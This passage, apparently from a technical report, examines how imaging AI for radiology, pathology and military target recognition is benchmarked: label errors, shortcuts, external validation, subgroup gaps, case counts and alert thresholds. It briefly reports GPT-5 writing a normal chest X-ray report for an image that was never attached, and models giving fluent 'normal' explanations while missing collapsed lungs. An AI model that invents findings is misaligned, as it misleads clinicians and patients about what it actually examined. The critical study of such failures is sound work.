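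Later work cast doubt on the labels too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to flag suspicious labels and paid people to check them. They estimated that about 6% of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set had wrong labels. Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated about 0.3% for Karpathy's images. The figures differ partly because the later count includes images that show objects from two categories. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels and found that the best models' answers matched them better than the original labels did. Once a system makes fewer errors than the labels contain, a higher score may only mean it has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

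### CheXNet and pneumonia

In November 2017, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues at Stanford made a similar claim in medicine. In *CheXNet*, they claimed "radiologist-level" detection of pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had trained a network on a public collection of about 112,000 X-rays. The labels came from software that searched the radiologists' written reports for the names of 14 conditions.

For the comparison, four Stanford radiologists with between 4 and 28 years of experience marked 420 X-rays for signs of pneumonia. They saw only the view from the front, without the patient's history. The team scored each reader, human or machine, on agreement with the others, using the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity:

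F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though one of the four scored 0.442.

An F1 score of 0.387 is low. A radiologist with equal precision and sensitivity at that score would find fewer than four in ten of the cases a colleague had marked as pneumonia. Doctors diagnose pneumonia partly from fever, cough and blood tests, so an X-ray alone often can't confirm the diagnosis. The test therefore showed that CheXNet agreed with four radiologists slightly more than they agreed with one another, but not which of them was right about the patients.

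Luke Oakden-Rayner, an Australian radiologist, looked through samples of the public collection soon afterwards and found that many labels didn't match the images. He also questioned whether labels such as "pneumonia", "consolidation" and "infiltration", which overlap on an X-ray, were clear enough for a network to learn. Many of the X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung already had a chest drain in place, so a network could score well by detecting the drain. His criticism applies most directly to the training data and to CheXNet's scores on conditions other than pneumonia, because the four radiologists had freshly labelled the 420 images used for the pneumonia test.

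### General models against radiologists

More recent comparisons involve general models rather than specialised ones like CheXNet. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested four radiologists, four trainees and five models on 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. They had to name the single most specific diagnosis for each one, with half a point for a partly correct answer. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%.

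Two radiologists picked the cases from colleagues' submissions, looking for hard images that had one clear diagnosis and didn't require laboratory results. This selection favors experienced radiologists and excludes both ordinary normal scans and scans that nobody can interpret with confidence. The 83% and 30% are therefore exam scores and don't measure error rates in daily practice.

Two months later, the same laboratory ran the newly released Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same 50 cases. The model scored 51% through the ordinary website and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning, so Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, called it the first general model to beat the trainees. That conclusion depends on the trainees' overall score of 45%, which doesn't fit the other scores in the original paper. The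 trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Weighted by the number of cases, the three scores average 56%, which would put the trainees about level with Gemini.

The laboratory's second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and requires a confidence level with each answer. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. Two models that each got 120 cases right with full confidence would have the same accuracy but could have very different scores. At ten points a case, a model that answered "I don't know" to the other 80 would score 1,200, while one that gave confident wrong answers to them would score 400.

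Under RadLE 2.0's scoring, which penalises confident errors, radiologists earned 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, earned 758. On plain accuracy, however, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Someone could therefore cite the same test as evidence of near-human performance or of a clear gap. The points score is more relevant for a system that closes cases alone, because nobody will catch its confident errors.

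The form of the question matters as much as the scoring. *CaseScope* (2026) tests diagnosis from microscope images of tissue, which is pathologists' work. On 120 multiple-choice cases, two first-year residents averaged 60.0%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 77.5% and GPT-5.6-sol scored 75.8%. When they had to name the exact diagnosis without a list of options, the residents fell to 40.0%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 67.5% and GPT-5.6-sol to 42.5%. GPT-5.6-sol's lead over the residents shrank from nearly 16 points to 2.5, while Claude's grew from 17.5 to 27.5. At least in this comparison with two residents, current models can outperform beginners on the harder task too.

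General models do badly on other tests. The Australian company Harrison.ai ran several on mock versions of the exam that British radiologists take to qualify, and none passed a single sheet, according to the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The company sells a competing radiology model and estimated the pass marks for one of the two exams itself. In *Domain beats generalist where it counts*, it calls its own model's exam result internal and "not the final word" because it hasn't released the questions. Every sheet in that exam also consists of 25 abnormal X-rays, so a pass doesn't show that a model can recognise a normal one.

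A test set with a larger share of positive cases than a model would see in use can also make its results look better. *From Density to Biopsy Decisions and Malignancy Prediction* (2026) tested general models on mammograms from 215 cases, of which 145 were candidates for biopsy. GPT-5.2 identified 85.5% of the candidates and correctly cleared 52.9% of the others. Because most cases were candidates, 79% of its alerts were correct. At the same two rates, about 1% of its alerts would be correct in a population where only six in 1,000 had the finding, as with cancer in Norwegian screening.

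### Right answers without the image

A model can sometimes answer questions about a picture correctly from the wording alone. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mirage* by leaving out the images without telling the models. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images.

Scores without the images include lucky guesses, so they overstate how much the models worked out from the text. One of the medical benchmarks has five options per question, so blind guessing would score 20%. GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% on it with the images and 43.9% without them, keeping about half of its advantage over guessing. Gemini 3 Pro dropped from 77.8% to 37.9%, keeping less than a third. Both models used the images, but Gemini depended on them much more, which their ordinary scores don't show.

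Asadi and colleagues then dropped every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 74–77% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models in two. Chance accounts for some of the loss, since if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about half of the questions (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49). The method is useful for comparing those three models, but it doesn't show that three-quarters of the questions can be answered from the text alone.

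*ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on 100,000 of the questions and answers. On questions held back from training, it scored higher than all the leading image models and more than ten percentage points above the radiologists' average. The model had learned patterns in how the questions were written.

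*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found a cruder version of the same effect. A text-only model scored 55.3% on chest X-ray questions, higher than two systems that had the image. When asked whether a finding was present, the model answered yes 92.6% of the time. It scored this well only because the questions so often asked about findings that were present.

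A stricter test is to change the image and keep the question the same. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used software to erase polyps, tumours and other lesions from medical images and fill the gaps with plausible tissue. As a control, the same software altered a patch of the same shape elsewhere in the image but not the lesion. A model that relies on the image should stop reporting the lesion after the first edit but not after the second. Nine current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions.

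The erasing was imperfect. Two trainee doctors who didn't know which images had been edited also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been correct. The evidence is stronger for colonoscopy, where the doctors' readings better supported the erasures and the leading models still reported 45% of erased polyps. A small model that Gurram had trained for the task reported only 1% of them. But on X-rays from a new source, the small model found none of 48 collapsed lungs, so passing this test didn't make it safe for general use.

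Graders can also check the explanation a model gives for its answer. In *ClinEdge* (2026), an expert fails a response that picks the right option after misreading the image. The expert has to compare the explanation with the image, because a model can write a convincing explanation without seeing one. GPT-5 was asked to interpret a chest X-ray that nobody had attached, and it wrote a structured report of clear lungs and a normal heart. In a hospital, a model could therefore report normal findings for a patient whose scan failed to upload.

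### Maven's 60% and the analysts' 84%

In the one widely repeated comparison of military computer vision with people, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts identified 84%. Maven's figure fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times repeated these numbers in 2026 and credited them to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*. Manson had visited the 18th Airborne Corps and received an unclassified demonstration of the Maven Smart System, according to Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, says that the figures came from tests with analysts working with the corps, that the training data consisted largely of desert scenes, and that Maven did worse elsewhere.

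Neither account gives the number of images, the kinds of object, the time per image or the source of the correct answers. It also isn't clear what the 60% is a percentage of. If the images contained 100 tanks, Maven may have found 60 and missed 40, which would be a sensitivity of 60%. Or 60 of every 100 alerts may have been correct, which would be a precision of 60% and would leave analysts to dismiss the other 40 as false alarms. Or Maven may have correctly named 60 of 100 vehicles that were already marked on the images. The analysts' 84% is just as unclear, since they may have seen different images or had intelligence that the software lacked.

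The figures still deserve some weight because the Pentagon had little reason to supply numbers that made its own system look poor. Other accounts also point to weak performance in unfamiliar conditions. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's later book on the project, Kraus (2026) writes that more than half of the detections by Maven's first models in Somalia in 2017 were wrong. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*, reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. Military Times recounts that a separate Air Force targeting tool reported 90% confidence in 2021 but was right about 25% of the time in real conditions.

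All of these figures describe old models. Military Times reported the 60% figure in the present tense two years after Bloomberg published it, by which time NGA could have retrained or replaced the software. No accuracy figure for the current models appears to be public. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and that its budget is classified. Critics therefore can't treat 60% as Maven's accuracy today, but no published evidence shows that its accuracy has improved. A headquarters with access to the classified results should ask for counts of hits, misses and false alarms, separated by type of object and terrain.

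### A checklist applied to ReXVQA

Pal and colleagues claimed a milestone for AI on chest X-rays. Google's MedGemma answered 83.84% of a sample of ReXVQA questions correctly, compared with 77.27% for the best human reader. Six questions help in judging how well this result supports the claim.

1. What was the task? Each reader chose one of four answers to a question about an X-ray. A radiologist at work gets no such options and has to notice the finding unprompted.

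2. Which images did the test use? The team drew 200 cases at random from a collection covering four US health systems, which is better than picking them by hand. The percentages correspond to 166 and 153 correct answers out of 198. MedGemma's lead is therefore 13 questions, and chance alone could move either score by five or six points.

3. Who were the people? They were three residents, doctors still training in radiology, who scored 66%, 70% and 77%. The paper also calls them radiologists and experts. With so few readers, a different third resident could have changed the result.

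4. How much time and context did they have? The task supplied the X-rays, the question and the options, but no patient history or earlier examinations, which a hospital radiologist can usually consult. Anyone who cites the result should also be able to say how long the residents had for each question.

5. Whose answer counted as true? GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the questions and answers from the original radiologists' reports without seeing the X-rays. An early check of 120 questions found that 10.8% had more than one valid answer. The team then revised its method and later found two errors in 300 questions. But if the original radiologist missed something, the answer key is wrong too. *Rethinking AI Benchmarks in Radiology* recommends asking whether several experts set the labels, how experienced they were and how they settled disagreements.

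6. Could a system do as well without the image? Asadi and colleagues' text-only model did. This doesn't prove that MedGemma ignored the X-rays, but it means that a high score on ReXVQA can't show that it used them.

MedGemma chose the expected answer 13 more times than the best of three trainees, on questions that a model can learn to answer without seeing an X-ray. That might justify testing it on a hospital's own images, but it doesn't support letting the model report on them alone.

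## Testing the system on the images it will meet

Whoever runs a trial of the system on local images should define the intended use, collect the images, set the reference standard and choose the subgroups before seeing any results. The system then runs on live images while nobody acts on its output, and experts examine what it missed. The local images must not have been used to build the system, which makes the trial an external validation.

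### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and trained it on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The team set the threshold so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test. It then correctly cleared 71% of the X-rays without pneumonia from the first two sources, but only 23% of those from Indiana.

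At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have reached an AUROC of 0.861. A network can do this because each hospital's X-rays have distinguishing features. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from both. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Features like these are called shortcuts because they predict the right answer in the training data without being signs of the disease.

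The team tested this explanation with training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 and 0.641. The stronger shortcut raised the score on the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana, so a buyer who compared only the training hospitals' scores would have chosen the network that did worse in Indiana.

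### How often accuracy falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 published algorithms with both internal and external results. Of these, 70 (81%) did worse on the external images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86 (49%) and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). No characteristic of the studies predicted the size of the drop, so a buyer can't estimate the drop on local images from the published paper.

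The review mixed different diseases and measures, and the external test sets were typically small. Yu and colleagues warn that a better external score may come from leaked or unrepresentative data. Developers have a reason not to publish poor external results, so the true share of algorithms that perform worse on external data may be higher than 81%.

Later work has found the same pattern. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several network designs across public collections of chest X-rays. All did well on the collection they were trained on and poorly on the others. They usually kept their sensitivity but lost specificity, so a hospital would first notice the problem as a large number of false alarms. How much performance dropped depended more on the pair of collections than on the network design. *Assessing the generalizability of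 artificial intelligence in radiology*, which covered 2022 to 2025, found only six studies that met its criteria, and all six used past images.

The evidence so far is that foundation models still have this problem, even though developers pretrain them on very large, more varied collections before adapting them to a task. Five partner institutions tested the 3D radiology models in *nnFoundation* (2026) without the developers' involvement, and the results varied more than in the developers' own benchmark. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that, in all but one of the models it examined, the hospital a microscope image of tissue came from influenced how the model grouped it more than the type of cancer did. Zech and colleagues had found the same kind of trace of the hospital seven years earlier.

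Many researchers still skip external validation. In October 2026, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* reported that only 18.8% of studies included any.

### Defining the use and collecting the images

The description "Finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which images belong in the test. A testable version is "Alerts the radiologist to collapsed lungs in emergency patients who have not yet had treatment."

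Images can differ between departments of the same hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A system built on ward images could therefore use the make of machine as a shortcut, and the hospital would need to test it on emergency department images to find out.

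Public collections are a poor substitute for local images, because many models have already been trained on them. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, checked the published list of images used to pretrain RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray model. The list contained 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images, or 91%. The pretraining didn't use the images' labels, so RAD-DINO hadn't memorised the answers, but the test no longer measured how it performs on new images. A tester should take consecutive local cases from a recent period, including the blurred and badly positioned ones, and ask the vendor to confirm in writing that none were used in training.

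The reference standard can also differ between sites. Part of the gap in pneumonia rates arose because Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Public labels also contain mistakes. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung disease. For a local test, experts should judge the images without seeing the system's answers, and also use results from biopsies or later scans where these exist. An intelligence agency can use sharper images or reports from the ground, but will have them for only some places.

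### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured how much the chest drains in CheXNet's data affected its performance. Chest drains are tubes that let out the air around a collapsed lung. The copy of CheXNet they studied had an AUROC of 0.87 for collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed its misses and noticed that many of the patients had no drain. The team then labelled the whole test set by whether a drain was present, and found an AUROC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

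The overall score looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. With that mix, a system that finds 95% of cases with a drain and 60% of those without one would have an overall sensitivity of 88% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%), although it would miss 40% of the untreated patients, who need help urgently.

A category can contain unlabelled subgroups on which the system may do much worse, a problem Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification. It can occur even when the system hasn't learned a shortcut. In their study, a hip-fracture system detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones, which are also harder for people to detect.

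External validation alone may not reveal that a system is detecting chest drains rather than collapsed lungs. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so, as Zech and colleagues point out, a system that relies on common medical practice may do well at a new hospital and still be of little use. The tester has to test treated and untreated cases separately.

Pretrained models still use this shortcut. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text. Five were better at finding collapsed lungs when the patients had drains, and the sixth did no better than guessing. Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller gap in one of the same models after training a new final layer, with an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The true size of that gap is uncertain because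 software had labelled the drains in X-rays without a collapsed lung, and three of the five "no drain" images that the team inspected contained a drain.

An average over several diseases can hide an even larger failure. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked five open models 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma-4B had the best overall accuracy, 69.8%, ahead of Lingshu-7B at 62.0%. But of the 432 X-rays with a collapsed lung, Lingshu identified 67% and MedGemma 38%. Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, identified none and wrote fluent explanations of why the lungs looked normal. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger identified 4%. These are not leading models, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems. Still, a hospital that wanted help finding collapsed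 lungs and chose by overall accuracy would have chosen MedGemma over Lingshu, which found far more of them.

### Results by sex, age and race

Hospitals usually record sex and age, and some record race, so these subgroups are easy to include in a test. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the model CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 chest X-rays. CheXzero matched or beat the radiologists on three findings, but its rate of missed disease varied more between patient groups than theirs did. On a much larger collection from Boston, it wrongly labelled women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients as healthy more often than other patients.

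Yang and colleagues also tested 48 findings on Spanish X-rays. Miss rates for men and women differed by more than five percentage points on 31 of the findings. The largest gap, 24 points for multiple nodules, is based on only 102 cases, so chance could move it by more than ten points either way.

Lotfinia and colleagues offer an explanation for some of these gaps. They built 117 chest X-ray models and tested them at the two US hospitals in their data that recorded race. Within each hospital, no model had a significant difference in AUROC between race groups. But when every patient was judged by the same threshold, false-alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 clear X-rays. A model can rank patients equally well within two groups and still give one group generally higher scores. The same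 threshold then produces more false alarms in that group and more misses in the other. The hospital may be able to correct this without retraining the model.

A non-significant difference doesn't prove equality. At the first hospital, the test would typically have missed a gap in AUROC smaller than about 0.08. Age also followed a different pattern. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 models had a significant gap in AUROC between age groups, and for those models moving the threshold wouldn't be enough.

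Pooling data from several hospitals can make a gap between groups look larger. When Lotfinia and colleagues combined all their data, the median gap in false alarms between race groups rose to 21 per 100. All the Hispanic patients in the test came from Boston and most of the Asian patients from Stanford, so part of that gap was a difference between hospitals. A gap can also look larger when one group has chest drains more often than the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a gap between men and women in detecting collapsed lungs was no longer significant once the two groups had drains equally often.

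A general model's accuracy may also differ between groups because the user can state the patient's race and sex in the question. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex. Accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons with a basic prompt, and in none when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Newer models may behave differently, but because the prompt affected these results, a hospital should test the exact prompt it will use.

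The tester should name the subgroups before looking at the results. Even if a system treats everyone alike, chance will make some group come out worst, and someone who searches through enough groups will find one with alarming results. Someone who wants a good result can also leave out the groups that did badly. For most medical systems, the list should include the machine, the department and prior treatment as well as sex, age and race.

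### Running silently and examining the misses

In a silent run, the system processes images as they arrive and stores its answers where readers can't see them. Patients get their usual care, and the hospital learns how many alerts to expect on an ordinary day. A silent run also tests the path from the camera to the software. Zech and colleagues discovered only by looking at the images that Mount Sinai stored its emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. A cleaned-up test collection might not have contained that problem.

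Models that read satellite images need the same kind of trial. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) compared a model's results on its original data with its results on images from a new satellite, Kanyini. On the new images, the model was much worse at detecting clouds and slightly better at detecting floods. Sensors differ in calibration, noise and response to each colour band, so they record different values for the same patch of ground.

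After the run, the tester compares the system's stored answers with the readers' reports and with later diagnoses. This comparison finds cases that the system missed and a person caught. To find cases that both missed, an expert has to re-read a random sample of the images that neither flagged.

The expert should then compare the misses to find what they have in common, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains. Software can help by grouping images that the network represents in similar ways. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried this on images of collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. The method found nothing useful in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that sorting results by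 recorded details, such as age or sex, can't expose a failure caused by a property of the image that nobody recorded.

### New sensors, angles and terrain

A tester can also look for shortcuts by hiding the object. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, did this with synthetic aperture radar images, which are made from radar echoes. On MSTAR, a standard test with ten military vehicles, a network named 99.1% of the vehicles correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every picture, leaving only a strip of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge, and trained and tested the network again. It still named 73.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

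The same thing happened on *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a newer and more varied collection of images of 40 civilian vehicles. Shaya trained a network on two simple kinds of terrain. It was right on 96.8% of new pictures from the same terrain and 22.8% of pictures taken among factories, city streets and woods. Hiding the background raised accuracy in these unfamiliar scenes to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network. A foundation model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more within familiar scenes, and scored 16.8% on unfamiliar ones.

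Viewing angle matters as much as terrain. Shaya trained networks on pictures taken at some angles above the horizon and tested them at others. The networks were right 57% of the time when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Training on more angles didn't help when the total number of pictures stayed the same. When most vehicles had training pictures at the test angle and a few did not, the network usually misidentified those few as one of the vehicles that had them, and its accuracy on them at the 45-degree gap fell from 22.4% to 9.0%. Intelligence agencies are likely to have such uneven collections, with many pictures of common vehicles and few of rare ones.

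Ordinary satellite pictures have similar problems. *SatDepth* (2025) describes models that matched satellite images well in a part of Jacksonville, Florida, that was left out of their training data, but badly in other cities. That part of Jacksonville had the same mix of satellite angles as the training pictures. An external test therefore needs unfamiliar angles as well as new ground. *A comprehensive and trustworthy benchmark of AI methods for change detection* (2026) lists seasonal vegetation, soil moisture and the angle of the sun among the things that change how the same kind of ground looks. An agency that tests only on summer images won't know how the system performs in snow.

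Real images of every combination of scene, season and weather are hard to get, so some researchers generate artificial ones. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026), Panev, Jeon and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army's research laboratory tested vehicle detectors on 5,453 artificial aerial images covering different conditions. The detectors did worst in urban and industrial scenes, and real images confirmed this. Adding about 2,000 real images of a type of scene where the detectors did poorly improved average precision by up to 13%.

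The US Air Force's overconfident experimental targeting tool also failed when the sensor and angle changed. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the test in Defense One's 2021 article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The tool's first data came from a sensor used to detect a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, used to detect several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the tool was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but confident that it was right 90% of the time.

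Simpson's figures are a spoken estimate, and the article doesn't give the number of images. The figures come from one deliberately changed test, so they aren't an error rate for Air Force systems in general. But they show why a tester can't use the system's own confidence to decide whether new images are too unfamiliar. An operator who accepted only detections with 90% confidence might have accepted most of the wrong ones. Simpson blamed the training data, and Defense One notes that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles are much harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

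### When an opponent adapts

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) separates ordinary variation, such as a vehicle's pose or noise in the radar image, from deliberate interference such as jamming. Snow makes vehicles harder to recognise regardless of their importance to an analyst, but an opponent hides the ones the analyst most wants to find and can change methods after learning what the system detects.

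If a system finds 95% of launchers in a fair sample of past images, an agency can expect about the same next month only if the launchers and the conditions stay similar. An opponent has a strong incentive to change them with camouflage or decoys. The opponent may learn from the missed 5% which conditions to copy, and the miss rate would then rise even if the software hasn't changed. Decoys cause false alarms, which use up analysts' time and can draw attention away from real targets.

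An agency should therefore report results against a deceptive opponent separately from results under natural variation. People outside the development team should try to fool the system, and repeat the exercise as methods of deception change. These tests can find weaknesses, but they can't reliably estimate average performance, because the next opponent may try something the testers didn't think of. Opponents could also exploit detailed results, which is a good reason to keep them secret. Hospitals rarely face a similar problem, since tumours don't change in response to detection software.

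### How many cases the test needs

Even a perfect result means little if the test contained few real cases. Suppose a system's true miss rate is p. The chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A system that misses none of 100 real cases could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 real cases with no misses. If six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a programme has to screen about 50,000 women to find 300 cancers. If the system misses one, the test needs about 475 cancers, which means screening about 79,000 women.

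Most systems miss far more than 1% of what they are meant to find, and for them it matters how precisely the test measures the miss rate. Zech and colleagues tested their network on images from Indiana that included 39 cases of pneumonia, and it caught 38. Its sensitivity was therefore 97.4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 86.5% to 99.9%.

The calculation applies to each subgroup. If a group makes up 5% of the women screened and has the same cancer rate as the rest, the programme must screen a million women before it can claim a miss rate below 1% for that group. A hospital can save time by testing on past cancers from its archive, as long as it includes those that appeared between screenings. Otherwise the test will contain only cancers that somebody could see on the mammogram.

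The cases also have to be independent. Ten X-rays of one patient, or ten pictures of one launcher, provide much less evidence than ten separate cases. In Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray data, treating every image as independent made the chance variation in false-alarm gaps look about half its actual size.

For rare military objects, 300 cases may not exist. Cannaday and colleagues' search found all 16 known missile sites in its area, but with so few cases the true miss rate could be as high as 17%. That figure assumes the known sites are typical, and the best-hidden sites are the least likely to be known. An agency could reach 300 cases by combining several kinds of launcher, but this could hide a poor result on one kind, just as the cases with drains hid the poor result on untreated lungs.

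Generated images are one way to add test cases, and medicine is considering them too. Allyn reported that Aldo Badano of the US Food and Drug Administration told a radiology congress in 2025 that there would never be enough patient images to test every promising algorithm. Panev and colleagues found that generated images can show where a detector is weak. But if a detector finds all 300 launchers in a set of generated images, that result puts a limit on its miss rate only for launchers that look like those in the set.

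An agency with 16 examples should report the result as "none missed out of 16, true miss rate possibly up to 17%". That result doesn't justify taking analysts off an area where one missed launcher could lead to deaths.

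## Choosing the threshold for an alert

The number of cases a system misses depends on its threshold as well as its software, and an organisation can change the threshold without retraining the system. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* compared one system, at two thresholds, with human readers. At the developer's recommended threshold of 10, the system found the cancer in 282 of 318 affected breasts (88.7%). At a threshold of 4.5, where its specificity matched that of the human readers, it found 293 (92.1%).

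The developer knows how the scores behave, but the hospital knows how many follow-up appointments it can offer and how common the disease is among its patients. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* calls the threshold for software that reads chest X-rays a "programmatic decision." The overseer should therefore choose the threshold, or at least approve it, rather than accept the software's default.

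### Why most alerts are false when the target is rare

Suppose, using invented figures, that a programme screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, with a system that has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The system finds 54 of the cancers and misses 6. It also raises false alerts for 497 (5%) of the 9,940 women without cancer. Of the 551 alerts, 54 are correct, or about one in ten.

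Precision is this low because women without cancer outnumber women with it by 166 to 1. In a clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 women had cancer, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would find 1,800 cancers and raise 400 false alerts, so 82% of its alerts would be right.

The second illustration, also invented, is a search of 1,000,000 image tiles, 100 of which show a missile launcher. The agency can choose between two thresholds:

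| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| False-alert rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Launchers found | 90 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Precision | about 8% | about 41% |

At one minute per alert, an analyst needs about 18 hours to check the alerts from the looser threshold and just under three hours to check those from the stricter one. The looser threshold is therefore of little use if the agency has one analyst and needs an answer the same day, but the stricter one is unsafe if missing a single launcher could kill many people.

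Cannaday and colleagues faced a similar choice in their search for missile sites. One version of their second pass kept every known site but left 39 false candidates, while another left 11 but missed a known site. They calculated that a detector with 99% accuracy could make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres.

Test sets often overstate the share of alerts that will be correct in operation, because they contain as many positive images as negative ones. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches satellite radar images for internal waves, which travel beneath the surface of the sea. On a balanced test set, 79.4% of its alerts were correct. In operation, where about one image in twenty shows a wave, 19.2% were correct. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut the false alerts from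 26,472 to 6,193 but reduced sensitivity from 96.3% to 81.8%.

The team could accept the extra misses because the satellite returns to the same place every 12 days and each new model searches the whole archive again. Earlier, when the team had few confirmed waves to train on, it kept the threshold low to miss as few as possible. An agency looking for mobile launchers may not get a second chance, because a launcher can be gone by the satellite's next pass.

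### Weighing a miss against a false alert

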